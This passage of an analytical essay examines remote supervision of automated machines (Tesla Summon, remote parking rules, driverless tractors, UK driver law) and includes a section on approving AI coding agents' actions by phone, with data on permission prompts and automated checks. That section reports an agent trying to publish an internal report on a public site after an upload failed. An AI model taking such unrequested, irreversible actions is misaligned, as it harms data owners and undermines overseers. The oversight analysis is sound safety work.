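*Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control* (Singh, 2025) tested delays of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds on nine pilots, ranging from beginners to those with more than 100 hours of flying. They flew a racing course in a simulator while a headset recorded their brain activity, which software used to estimate their attention and stress. With the joystick at medium sensitivity, increasing the delay from 10 to 100 milliseconds raised the stress score by 13% for novices, 8% for intermediate pilots and 6% for advanced ones. Unlike novices, who reacted to what they saw, advanced pilots anticipated how the drone would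 respond.

This agrees with what the experienced drivers in Las Vegas said about braking early. But with only nine pilots, the differences between skill levels are based on a few people in each group. For novices at 100 milliseconds, Singh's text gives increases of 20 to 25%, while the accompanying table gives 11 to 18%. The results concern effort, so they don't show whether delay made anyone crash.

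Kamtam and colleagues cite work on drones that found no effect from delays below 144 or 240 milliseconds and a significant effect at one second. Both findings could be right, because a pilot can work harder to maintain the same performance, and racing through tight turns is more sensitive to delay than most flying.

All these pilots were flying by hand. Someone watching a drone follow a cyclist autonomously has less to do until something goes wrong, but then has to notice a tree in the way, work out which way the drone is facing, and press a control. The bollard example allows one second for the human steps, which is probably too short here.

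### When reacting is enough

A supervisor can react in time to prevent a collision if the gap is longer than the stopping distance when the danger first becomes recognisable. With a total delay of 1.5 seconds, a gap of 3 metres is enough at speeds up to about 6 km/h, and a gap of 5 metres is enough up to about 9 km/h. At Summon's top speed, the supervisor needs a gap of more than 7.5 metres, which is wider than a typical lane between two rows of parked cars.

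Some hazards are visible early enough for the supervisor to stop the car. In 2019 Roddie Hasan saw an SUV approaching his summoned Tesla and let go of the button in time. The same was probably possible in the three crashes for which NHTSA describes the supervisor's response. A gate arm across an exit lane should be visible from well over 7 metres away, and the snow on the two blocked cameras was visible in the app before the cars hit anything. Better attention might have prevented these three crashes, but a shorter delay would probably have made little difference.

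The parked car in the next bay, however, may be only 60 cm away. To stop within that distance after a 1.5-second delay, the summoned car would have to move at less than 1.4 km/h. A driver in the seat, with a one-second delay, could stop in time from just under 2 km/h. This fits the complaint of the Model X owner who stood 6 metres away with a clear view and still saw the car turn into the one beside it. When the gap between cars is this small, telling people to watch more carefully won't prevent many crashes.

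The car's own braking can work there because it doesn't depend on the person or the phone. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes (again an illustrative figure), it needs 0.74 metres to stop at 5 km/h, compared with 2.40 metres when the supervisor indoors triggers the braking. At 13 km/h it needs 3.3 metres, so it will hit anything that appears closer than that unless it brakes harder or was already going more slowly.

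Automatic braking depends on the car detecting the obstacle, which it hasn't done in the bollard example. Lower speed helps either way. Covering the first 5 metres at 2 km/h instead of 5 km/h would add about five seconds to a session and give a supervisor who can see the bollard a chance to stop the car in time. Even 2 km/h would be too fast to avoid hitting the car 60 cm away.

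## The held button as proof of attention

A held button lets the machine move only while someone presses it. Its original purpose is to stop the car when the person lets go, and it does this well, apart from the delays that affect any remote command. Regulators and car makers have since also treated the pressing as a sign that the supervisor is paying attention, but the case for this use is much weaker.

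### How Summon got its held button

When Tesla first released Summon in early 2016, the supervisor started the car with one press on the key fob or tap in the app and stopped it with another, without having to hold a button down. The car moved at about 1 mph (1.6 km/h) for up to 33 feet (10 metres), and Tesla told users to stay within 10 feet.

Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried the feature and worried that in an emergency a user might drop the fob or press the wrong part of it, since the buttons had no markings. When the testers closed the iPhone app while the car was moving, the car kept going. It also hit large objects, such as a duffel bag and a bicycle, without stopping. One tester damaged a wheel against a kerb in his garage because he couldn't stop the car in time.

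Consumer Reports asked for a dead man's switch, a control that works only while someone holds it, like the ones on lawnmowers. BMW already had one for remote parking on its 7-Series in Europe. Tesla agreed within weeks of launching Summon. It limited the feature to the phone app and required users to keep a finger on the screen, though a button on the fob could still stop the car.

With the old control, the car kept moving until it received a command to stop, even if the user dropped the fob or closed the app. The new control lets the car move only while the car receives a continuous signal. Smart Summon kept this design in 2019. According to CleanTechnica's *Consumer Reports Calls Tesla Smart Summon “A Science Experiment”* (2019), when the user released the button, the car came to a full stop and waited for further instructions.

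Consumer Reports argued only that the user needed a foolproof way to brake the car if it couldn't avoid every obstacle. Lawnmowers have the same kind of control, which stops the machine when the user lets go, and people don't treat holding the handle as evidence that the user is looking where they're mowing.

### From pressing to watching

As an argument, the second job looks like this:

- The supervisor is pressing the button.
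- Pressing it takes intent.
- So the supervisor is watching the car.

The first step is usually true, but the car receives only a signal that something is touching the screen. The finger could belong to a child who has picked up the phone, or the app could have frozen with the touch still registered.

Pressing the button takes intent, but holding it down mostly takes keeping the thumb still. People hold shopping bags and handrails while thinking about something else, and a Summon session can last seven and a half minutes. A frightened person may also grip tighter instead of letting go. For this reason, hand controls for industrial robots often have a switch with a middle position, unlike an ordinary on-screen button. Squeezing the switch hard stops the robot, just as letting go does.

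Even if both steps hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who presses the button wants the car to keep moving, but a person who trusts the car may want that while looking at something else.

A rough calculation shows how little the button adds. Suppose that 80% of supervisors are watching the car at a given moment, and that all of them are pressing because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that 95% of the others are pressing too. The probability that a supervisor who is pressing is also watching is then:

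0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95) = about 0.81

In this made-up example, holding the button raises the estimated chance that the supervisor is paying attention from 80% to 81%. The increase will be similarly small whenever distracted people press nearly as reliably as attentive ones. The button is far better at ruling out absence, since a supervisor who has dropped the phone or put it down isn't pressing.

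The two snow crashes are the clearest counterexample. Neither user stopped the car, although the app showed the blocked camera. NHTSA does not say that they were holding the button, but they presumably were, because Summon moves the car only while someone holds it down. They would have been holding it whether they missed the snow or saw it and trusted the software.

Releasing the button is better evidence of attention than holding it. When Roddie Hasan let go because an SUV was approaching his Tesla, he showed that he had been watching. Comparing when supervisors let go with when the danger appeared would therefore reveal more about their attention than records of pressing would.

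BMW's own advice implies that holding the button does not guarantee attention. On BMW's British website, *Parking Assistant Professional* describes parking by "simply tapping and holding", but also warns drivers to be alert and ready to act at all times. The Maltese page of the same name says the car will drive itself into a space "while you watch and relax".

### The UN conditions for remote controlled parking

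The UN's requirements for remote controlled parking came into force in October 2017 as part of Regulation No. 79. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90* (2018) reproduces the text. The driver starts the manoeuvre, but the system controls it, and the driver can't directly control the steering, acceleration or braking through the phone or fob. The driver has to keep the button pressed and stay within 6 metres of the car. The car must "stop immediately" if the driver lets go, the device goes out of range or the signal fails. It must also stop if somebody opens a door or the boot.

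The same text limits the speed to 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h, and requires the car to detect obstacles and stop for them. Until there was an agreed test for this, manufacturers had to supply their own documents and evidence.

British law has the same three conditions, which the UK government (2018) explained when it introduced them. All three concern the device: whether someone is pressing it, how far it is from the car and whether it has a signal. A driver 5 metres away with a thumb on the screen can meet all three with their back to the car.

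The 2017 text gives no reason for continuous pressing. It lists continuous pressing with range and signal, and a failure of any of them has the same result, so the drafters may well have thought of the pressing as a way to stop the car.

An unsure driver with a plain held button can only stop the car or let it carry on. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the industry groups CLEPA and OICA proposed in September 2025 to let the driver slow the manoeuvre as well, and that the UN forum has since adopted this in a new series of amendments. Slowing down could help more than it seems to, because a slower car needs much less room to stop. A driver who slows the car because something looks wrong also gives real evidence of attention.

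### Hong Kong's 2025 specification

The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Technical Guideline for Remote Control Parking Function* sets stricter and more complete conditions. It builds on the UN rule and adds a limit on travel and a much lower maximum speed. The guideline dates from February 2025, just before the law changed to let drivers hold a phone to park remotely. The table compares the guideline and the UN rule with Summon.

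| | UN rule (2017 text) | Hong Kong | Summon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest the phone can be from the car | 6 m | 6 m | 85 m to start, 100 m once moving |
| Farthest the car can travel | No limit | 12 m | 475 m |
| Top speed | 10 km/h | 2 km/h | 13 km/h |

In Hong Kong, the driver must be outside the car, keep the control active and keep the signal unbroken. If any of these conditions fails, or the phone is more than 6 metres away, the system must end the manoeuvre immediately. The car must be able to detect road users, other vehicles and obstacles around it. The manufacturer must submit a test report, an independent certificate and the instructions for users, and notify the department of later software updates to the parking system.

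At 2 km/h, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 12 metres. Most people can watch a car for that long, but their attention has far more time to wander during seven and a half minutes of Summon. The low speed also makes the stop command useful. A supervisor beside the car who sees a bollard a metre behind it can stop the car about 23 cm short of the bollard. At the UN's limit of 10 km/h, the same person would need 4.9 metres to stop the car.

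Neither the UN rule nor the Hong Kong guideline defines "immediately" as a maximum delay, in seconds or metres, before the brakes act.

The Transport Department says the driver should stay close so they can monitor and control the vehicle. Its conditions require a check that the driver's phone is close, but rely on the driver to do the monitoring. Hong Kong's approach still seems sound, because a lapse of attention can do much less harm when the vehicle moves at walking pace or slower and travels only the length of two or three parked cars.

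### Walking in place of pressing

Car makers later proposed parking without a held button. The car would detect the driver's position and movement, and the driver would keep it going by continuing to move. In February 2020 OICA showed the UN working party a video demonstration, *Remote-controlled parking*. A written proposal followed, but the working party ran out of time to review it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

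OICA submitted a formal version that November. GlobalAutoRegs' summary describes continuous movement as an alternative to continuous pressing "as a means to assure driver attentiveness". By then, the button's second function, showing attention, had become the basis for replacing it. Anything that shows attention equally well can replace pressing if that is its purpose, but if the purpose is to stop the car, the replacement has to make stopping just as easy.

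When the working party discussed the proposal in February 2021, the British expert asked what would ensure that the driver knew how to stop the car. With a remote control, the device is the interface between the driver and the car, whereas in the new system the interface would be the driver's own body.

A held button needs almost no explanation, and a person who drops the phone releases the button and stops the car. If the driver instead has to walk to keep the car moving, standing still presumably stops it. But a driver who sees a child behind the car may run towards the child, and if the software treats running as continued movement, the car will keep going with the child behind it.

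Germany suggested sending the question to a task force, and France and the Netherlands agreed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK submitted written comments in April, the working party approved an amended text in May, and the countries applying the regulation adopted it in November 2021 by 34 votes to none, with one abstention.

A correction adopted in 2026 appears to answer the British question. Under its wording, the driver must be able to switch off a movement-based system through "a simple and obvious action that will be recognised by the system" (GlobalAutoRegs). The requirement probably dates from 2021, because Japan's January 2026 paper behind the correction only fixed a wrong paragraph number and a misspelling (GlobalAutoRegs). The system has to recognise the action because even an obvious one is no use if the car doesn't respond to it. But the wording doesn't specify the action,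 so it could differ between makes, and a driver used to one car could do the wrong thing with another.

Walking is a little better evidence of attention than holding a button. It is harder to do by accident, and it can free the driver from looking at a screen. But people walk while reading messages, and a driver walking through a car park has to watch their own path as well as the car's.

India's 2024 parking rules still accept only a held button. The Automotive Research Association of India's *Automotive Vehicles — Steering Equipment’s — Method of Evaluation* (2024) follows the UN text almost word for word but lacks the movement option. The drafters may have worked from a version of the UN rule that predated this option, rather than rejecting it.

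### When the connection fails

A held button also handles a lost connection. If the supervisor lets go or the connection breaks, the car stops receiving the signal that allows it to move, so it can respond to both in the same way.

The designer has to choose how long a gap in the signal counts as a lost link. If the car stops after a tenth of a second without a signal, ordinary variation in the network will cause needless stops. If it waits half a second, it travels another 28 cm at 2 km/h, or 1.8 metres at Summon's top speed. Mercedes-Benz warns that snowfall or heavy rain may cause connection problems with the phone, so the weather that covers a camera may also interrupt the link. The lost link could then prevent a crash by stopping a car whose supervisor hasn't noticed the snow.

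At parking speeds, stopping is nearly always safer than going on, though a stopped car can be a nuisance, or a hazard if it is halfway across a traffic lane. The driver can walk over and get in. After a cancelled manoeuvre, Mercedes lets the driver take over or send the car back to where it started.

A drone can stop in the air, but it can't stay there indefinitely because hovering runs down the battery. Without a link, the supervisor can't tell the drone where to land. If it hovers until the battery is nearly empty, it has to come down on whatever is below, which could be water or a busy road.

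Camera drones therefore usually fly home when they lose the link. This is sensible, but the drone then makes a long journey while nobody can command it. From 4 km away, roughly the distance to Hoffman Island, the flight takes nearly seven minutes at 10 metres per second. The pilot in that case lost the signal and assumed that the drone was flying back, but it had already hit a helicopter.

Someone who has kept the drone in sight can at least watch it return and warn people near the landing spot, but they can't make it swerve or wait. Most of their influence comes before take-off, when they set the return height.

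A held button would help only while the link works. A drone could follow a cyclist while the supervisor held the button, and hover when they released it. This would let the supervisor pause the flight quickly, but if the link then failed, the drone would still have to fly home or land on its own.

### Other checks on attention

Ford has patented ways to make the phone's touch control more demanding. In *Interface verification for vehicle remote park-assist*, the app briefly hides its controls when the driver tries to start parking. If the touch continues while they are hidden, parking doesn't begin. This check should catch a frozen screen or an object resting on the phone. It might also catch a driver who isn't looking, but only at the start.

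RPX's *Advanced User Interaction Features for Remote Park Assist* describes another Ford design, in which the driver moves a finger along a track on the screen. The car drives only while the phone sends messages in response to that movement. A resting thumb would no longer be enough, so the movement is better evidence of intent than a held button. But following the track is likely to make drivers look at the phone when they should mostly be watching the moving car, so the check could reduce the attention it is meant to secure. Both documents are patents, and a patent doesn't have to show that drivers notice more hazards.

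Timed prompts are common inside cars. For lane keeping, the Australian text of the UN steering rule requires a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a sound after at most 30. The system must switch off within 30 seconds of the sound starting, so a driver can go up to a minute without holding the wheel. Under the same limits, Hong Kong's 12-metre manoeuvre would be over before the sound. Summon at top speed could cover 54 metres, enough to cross many car parks, in the 15 seconds allowed before the visual warning.

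Shorter intervals between prompts would pull the supervisor's eyes from the car to the phone more often. Lu and colleagues found that people needed 7 to 12 seconds to build a good picture of a traffic scene, so answering a prompt every ten seconds might prove the supervisor's attention but keep them from knowing what is around the car. Neither a thumb on the screen nor a hand on the wheel shows where the person is looking.

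Gaze detection addresses that weakness more directly, because it can detect when somebody has turned away. Regulators are interested in at least its purpose for ordinary driving. The European Union prepared its position for a March 2026 vote on UN rules for warning drowsy and distracted drivers. Those rules are for a driver in the seat, who mostly needs to look through the windscreen, but a supervisor outside may be right to look at the phone, the car or the lane behind it, depending on what the car is doing.

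A phone's front camera could detect whether somebody is looking at the screen, but it would need the car's direction to recognise a glance past the phone at the car. The car's cameras might detect whether a person 6 metres away is facing it. At 85 metres the face would be much smaller in the image, and other people could be in the way. Even correct gaze detection can't show that the person has noticed a low bollard or expects the car to hit it.

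A fair trial would put an unexpected obstacle in the car's path and count how many supervisors let go in time. It could compare a plain held button with the moving finger, prompts and gaze detection. A safety driver or a soft obstacle would make the trial safe enough for ordinary owners.

Until there are results like that, the most promising time for a check is before the car moves, because the incidents NHTSA reviewed typically happened early in a session. The app could keep the button inactive until the supervisor had opened each view and confirmed that it was clear. In the two snow crashes, this would have shown the user the blocked picture when there was nothing else to watch, provided the snow was already on the camera. Regular users would probably learn to tap through the views without looking, so the app would need to vary the task, for example by asking which camera shows the nearest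 obstacle.

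## Being called by an alert instead of watching

In a second form of phone supervision, nobody watches the machine while it works. It sends a notification to the supervisor's phone when it needs a decision. The supervisor may be driving, eating lunch or sitting in a meeting. They look at what the phone shows, answer, and go back to what they were doing.

Alert-based supervision differs from Summon mainly in that the machine has to detect its own difficulty, whereas a Summon supervisor is supposed to see the bollard that the car has missed. A fault the machine can't detect therefore produces no alert. For example, the Teslas whose software missed the snow on their cameras would not have sent an alert.

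Records from self-driving test cars suggest that this gap matters. Mutzenich and colleagues report that Waymo's cars in California handed over to a human 110 times in 1.45 million miles (2.3 million km) in 2019. Sixty-one of the handovers involved the car's perception, and one recorded cause was "failure to detect an object correctly". If a car had not detected an object at all, presumably the person in the driver's seat noticed. With the seat empty, no call would have gone out. Mutzenich and colleagues don't report how many of the 61 cases were like this.

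A machine can also detect a problem too late. The software in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 did not determine that the car had to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the impact, when a phone notification would have been useless. Alerts therefore suit machines that can first make themselves safe, usually by stopping, and then ask for help.

False alarms are the opposite problem. In a British trial, a car mistook a cloud of exhaust smoke for a solid object and stopped. A supervisor who gets many false alarms may start answering them without looking.

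### 29 seconds and 162 seconds

After an alert, the supervisor has to work out what is going on. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which remote operators needed about 29 seconds to do this when the vehicle reported "plan failure", for example because the ground along its route was too bumpy. They needed 162 seconds on average when the vehicle asked for help but couldn't identify the cause. The figures probably come from the trials in arid and wooded terrain described in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004).

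Naming the problem may save less than 133 seconds, because the vehicles could name only the problems they could diagnose, and those may have been easier for people too. To measure the effect of the message alone, researchers would have to give operators the same problems with and without it. The message surely saves some time, since an operator who knows that the route failed can look straight at the ground ahead without also having to consider the sensors, the wheels and the software. The trials are also more than 20 years old, and better cameras and maps may have shortened both times.

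Even the shorter time is far too long for a moving machine. At 13 km/h, Summon's top speed, a car covers 105 metres in 29 seconds. In 162 seconds it covers 585 metres, which is more than Tesla allows for a whole session. If the machine has already stopped, the same delay usually just makes the task take longer.

In a related analysis, *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz (2004) concluded that one operator could feasibly control two such robots. An operator could also do other work while controlling one robot, but keeping the operator aware of the robot then became an issue. The same issue applies to anyone who supervises by alert, because they are doing other work nearly all the time.

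### The out-of-the-loop effect

People who leave a task to automation lose track of it and are slower to take over when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop effect.

Someone driving by hand constantly collects information. They feel how the car grips when they turn the wheel, and they remember the cyclist they passed ten seconds ago. When software drives, they don't need this information moment to moment, so they collect less of it. The more reliable the software is, the less reason they have to pay attention. When it fails, they have to work out what is happening around them before they can act sensibly.

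Studies of drivers in automated cars give much shorter times than the off-road trials. According to Mutzenich and colleagues, drivers who had been playing on a tablet took 5 to 8 seconds to take back control, and in a study on real roads the average was about 3 seconds. These drivers were sitting in the car and could see the road as soon as they looked up. A driver can also take control before understanding the situation, and may have both hands on the wheel in 3 seconds without having noticed a cyclist.

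Mutzenich and colleagues describe a remote operator who answers a call as dropping into a scene with no earlier exposure to it, so the operator has to build all three levels of situation awareness from scratch.

Many phone supervisors already know something about the scene when an alert arrives. A farmer knows the field and probably planned the tractor's route, so they know where the ditch is, but not that somebody parked a pickup beside it an hour ago. A useful alert would update that knowledge. Besides naming the problem, it could include a short recording of the moments before the machine stopped, which the supervisor missed.

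### Driverless tractors in California

Alerts seem well suited to tractors, which work slowly on private land and can usually stop in a field without getting in anyone's way. Monarch Tractor, a Californian manufacturer, told the state that its tractor "simply stops and calls for assistance" when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

Apps for such tractors typically show the machine's position on a map, the progress of the job and pictures from its cameras. If a fallen branch has stopped the tractor, one picture may be enough for the farmer to decide what to do, but if the alert reports only a general fault, they may have to study several views or go out to the field.

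Alerts don't help if the software mistakes a low irrigation valve for a weed, because the tractor then drives on without notifying the farmer.

Under California's workplace rules, a phone call can't replace the operator of self-propelled farm equipment. Section 3441(b) of the state's safety orders dates to 1977, according to Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*. As quoted by the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, it requires equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Cal/OSHA, which enforces the rule, reads it as requiring the operator to be on the equipment or at an alternate control location. The agency found no equivalent in federal rules.

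Accounts of the rule's purpose differ. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* says it was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines. Monarch Tractor traces it to early driverless tractors that followed furrows and could injure or kill people in their path. The first purpose matters much less when no one is aboard, but the second still applies because a tractor that fails to detect a farm worker can run them over before its owner gets a phone alert.

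In December 2021, Monarch asked California for an exception for tractors without an operator on board. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, the company based its proposed conditions on those of a temporary experimental permit it already had from Cal/OSHA. California denied the petition in 2022. Agri-Pulse reports that a later Cal/OSHA memo allows driverless tractors only if no workers are in the "zone of danger".

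The memo's condition concerns where the workers are, not whether the farmer is watching or how quickly the farmer answers an alert. That seems sensible, because a farmer waiting for an alert can't protect a worker the tractor has failed to detect. But somebody still has to make sure the field is empty and stays empty.

The condition also excludes a lot of useful work. In an earlier petition, another applicant told the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board that automated equipment would have to operate near people in many of its uses. The board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026, so the rule may change.

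### Approving a software agent's actions

AI software agents use a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer, such as finding a bug, editing the code and running the tests. They can request the user's permission before taking certain actions, and by 2026 users could answer from a phone. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) gives the example of a commuter whose coding agent, Codex, finds two ways to restructure some software and needs the commuter to choose one. GitHub lets users of its Copilot agent approve or deny requests to use a tool, a file path or a web address.

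The *Channels reference* from the AI company Anthropic explains how its coding agent, Claude Code, sends approval requests to a user's phone. When an action needs approval, the agent stops and waits while the software sends a message to a chat app on the phone. The user replies yes or no with a five-letter code that identifies the request. The same question stays open on the computer, and the first answer counts.

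The request contains the code, the name of the tool, a description of the action and the tool's exact input, such as the command that the agent wants to run. Anthropic explains in documentation from May 2026 that Claude normally writes the description for such commands itself. If the agent has misunderstood what its command will delete, its description will probably contain the same mistake, so a user who wants to check has to read the command.

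At that time the software cut the input to 200 characters, so the harmful part of a longer command could be missing from the phone screen. Anthropic's sample code for developers left the input out of the phone message altogether. Newer versions send up to 3,500 characters in full. They cut only the middle out of anything longer and note how many characters are missing. They also mask passwords and keys that the software recognises, but not the command, the file path or the destination.

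This is a clear improvement, although 3,500 characters would fill about three phone screens at 40 characters a line and 30 lines a screen. Even a complete command doesn't show what it will act on. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the folder is a spare copy that can be deleted harmlessly.

Users can find out more by opening the agent's own app. OpenAI's *Remote connections* lists code changes, test results, terminal output and screenshots among the things a Codex user can review by phone. Reading them takes much longer than typing "yes", so the prompt makes it easy to skip the review that would catch the user up on the agent's work.

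An iPhone's focus modes can also suppress or delay notifications, and battery saving can delay them on Android, Anthropic warns. Permission requests stay open until somebody answers, so a late notification usually only delays the work. A lost connection is more worrying, because an agent may carry on working and the error message doesn't show whether it has. A Summon car, by contrast, stops when it loses the phone's signal.

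### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one request in a hundred deserved a refusal. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back on some things, though a person may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

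An experiment described in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing harmful.) The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the commands through the automated check used in auto mode, in which software reviews each action and the user no longer has to. The check blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

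| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the human and the automated check both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer with a real customer database might read more carefully, or might read less carefully after months of harmless prompts. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habit. It differs from the out-of-the-loop effect, which occurs when supervisors have too little to do, because these testers had too many prompts to answer.

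Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers using auto mode propose about 25% more code changes.

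Many users had stopped relying on permission prompts anyway. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Earlier research by the company found that users skip approvals more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The share rises above 40% by the 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

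In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approvals. Auto mode calls the user less often, and a larger share of the calls concern something the check has found suspicious. But the user still depends on the check to catch dangerous actions. In the experiment it let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and in auto mode nobody would have received a prompt about them.

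### No line of sight, and sometimes an undo button

The vehicle findings may not hold for software agents. The times of 29 and 162 seconds come from people helping vehicles across rough ground, so they don't indicate how long a programmer needs to understand a command. Anthropic's experiment covers the relevant kind of decision, but the company doesn't report separate results for people answering by phone.

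A software agent also can't be watched directly. A Summon supervisor who distrusts the screen can look up at the car, but someone supervising an agent can only look at another screen, because the terminal output and the list of changed files are also records that software produces. Moving from a desk to a phone therefore takes away only a large display and a keyboard. A Summon supervisor who moves from the car park to the sofa loses more, because they can no longer see the car.

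Speed makes a bigger difference. A car takes time to reach a bollard, so a supervisor who lets go of the button may still prevent the collision. But an agent's command can delete a folder in a fraction of a second, before a notification reaches the phone, so a held button would be nearly useless. Human approval can prevent the damage only if the agent waits for it. Unlike a car in a traffic lane, an agent can usually wait for hours without danger.

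Unlike a car collision, some of an agent's actions can be reversed. Anthropic provides a way to rewind Claude's edits, so a user who finds a bad change later can often restore the earlier version. For such edits, checking the result afterwards may work better than approving each step from a phone, because the user can review all the changes together and run the tests.

Other actions are permanent. Anthropic graded the flagged sessions for harm on a ten-point scale, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live database at 7, and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. A backup may restore the deleted rows, but nobody can recall source code that strangers have copied. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt and asked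 the user what to do. Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

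## Who counts as the driver or pilot in law

A person who stands outside a machine and watches it may count as its driver or pilot in law, regardless of the term used in the manual. Someone who is the driver in law has duties that an ordinary customer doesn't, such as holding a licence and staying sober.

### Hong Kong's phone ban

According to the Hong Kong Transport Department, parking a car by phone counted as driving it, so it broke traffic regulations that forbade drivers to use a handheld phone while the car was moving. An amendment in force since 1 March 2025 lets drivers hold a phone for remote parking under set conditions.

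Hong Kong law still treats a person outside the car as its driver but makes an exception to one rule, so the other duties of a driver presumably still apply. Nobody may fit a car with remote parking unless the transport commissioner has approved the system in writing.

### The British definition of a driver

Britain made a similar exception to its phone ban in 2018, but its law is less clear about who is driving. The Road Traffic Act 1988 has no full definition of a driver. In *Remote Driving* (2022), the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, pieced one together from statutes and court cases.

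The Act keeps a provision from the days of early steam vehicles, in which one person steered and another worked the brakes and accelerator, and it treats both as drivers. Courts have also found two drivers in a modern car, in one case because a passenger had both hands on the wheel. In *Burgoyne v Phillips*, a drunk man sat behind the wheel, released the parking brake and let the car roll 30 feet (9 metres). The court held that he was driving, even though the steering was locked and the keys weren't in the ignition.

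A supervisor can be a driver without steering. The Law Commission's proposed definition covers anyone who steers, brakes, releases a brake or accelerates. It also covers anyone who watches the surroundings so they can do one of these things when necessary, if safety depends on their watching. By that definition, a Summon user is driving throughout the session, even if they never need to stop the car.

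Under the proviso about safety, someone who watches the road needlessly, such as a nervous passenger who screams at every hazard, isn't a driver. Remote assistants aren't drivers either, because they only advise the vehicle.

This seems a sensible place to draw the line, but a car that needs watching can look just like one that doesn't, so the owner has to learn from the manufacturer whether they legally count as the driver.

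### British rules on control, view and phones

No British law expressly requires a driver to be inside the car, but the Law Commission found several regulations that are hard to apply to someone outside it. These regulations cover only roads, meaning routes open to the public, so they exclude private driveways and may exclude car parks.

Regulation 104, whose wording dates from 1931, requires the driver to be in a position to have "proper control" and a full view of the road and traffic ahead. It is unclear whether someone who can stop the car but can't steer it has proper control. The Law Commission thought a court would be more likely to find proper control if the car had operated safely than if it had caused an accident, so a supervisor might learn whether their level of control was lawful only after a crash.

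The required view "ahead" isn't much help with a bollard behind a reversing car, unless a court takes "ahead" to mean the direction of travel. Thatcham Research and the insurers' association ABI wanted remote operators to have a view behind as well, for example when an automated vehicle has turned into a blind alley.

Regulation 107 forbids leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running. A court held that a van was unattended when a man left it running for ten minutes while he loaded frozen fish into a hotel refrigerator. A supervisor watching from the pavement is probably attending the car. Someone inside a shop who can't see the car, or couldn't stop a stranger from interfering with it, has a weaker claim to be attending it.

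Regulation 109 limits what a driver's screen may show. It allows camera pictures of the road and information about the vehicle, but a text message shown over the picture would be harder to justify.

The exception to the phone ban, in Regulation 110, covers only remote parking, with the same requirement to hold a button and the same 6-metre limit as the UN rule. The Law Commission thought it would probably cover bringing a car out of a garage to park it on the road. It is less clear that the exception covers fetching a car to drive away, which is what many people would want Summon for.

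### The Law Commission's line of sight test

The Law Commission would regulate drivers differently depending on whether they are within line of sight of the vehicle. Within line of sight, an ordinary individual can use remote parking or a summon feature, with a driver's normal responsibilities. Beyond line of sight, the Law Commission expects that a licensed organisation will always have to look after the connection and other aspects of safety.

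The Law Commission's test for driving beyond line of sight is whether the person relies on the connection to perceive the surroundings. Someone within line of sight may use parking cameras, but could still drive competently if the cameras failed. The Law Commission gives the example of a delivery pod with a remote driver in a vehicle behind it. The driver can see the pod's back and sides directly, but sees the road ahead only through a camera on the pod, so this counts as beyond line of sight.

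Under this test, a supervisor standing 3 metres in front of the car is arguably beyond line of sight, because they can't see a low bollard behind it without a camera. If they walk round to the side, they are within line of sight again. The test is closer to what matters for safety than a limit in metres, but a legal status that changes as someone walks round a car would be hard to enforce. It works better for deciding which kinds of service need a licence than for judging each moment of a parking manoeuvre.

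The Law Commission sent its advice to the government in February 2023. On its project page, *Remote driving*, it describes remote driving as being in a "legal grey area", neither prohibited nor expressly allowed. The uncertainty can deter useful projects and makes it harder to require safeguards. For driving beyond line of sight, the Law Commission recommended:

- a licensing scheme for companies that use remote drivers
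- a ban on driving from abroad until international agreements allow enforcement
- a short-term rule requiring a safety driver in the vehicle unless the government has issued a special order for it.

It also wanted the organisation, not the individual, to be responsible for safety in areas beyond the remote driver's knowledge or control. The argument for this seems just as strong for a car owner who can't see behind the bumper. But the proposal is for companies that employ remote drivers. A private owner has no such company, and the closest equivalent is the manufacturer.

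### Why a user-in-charge can't stand outside

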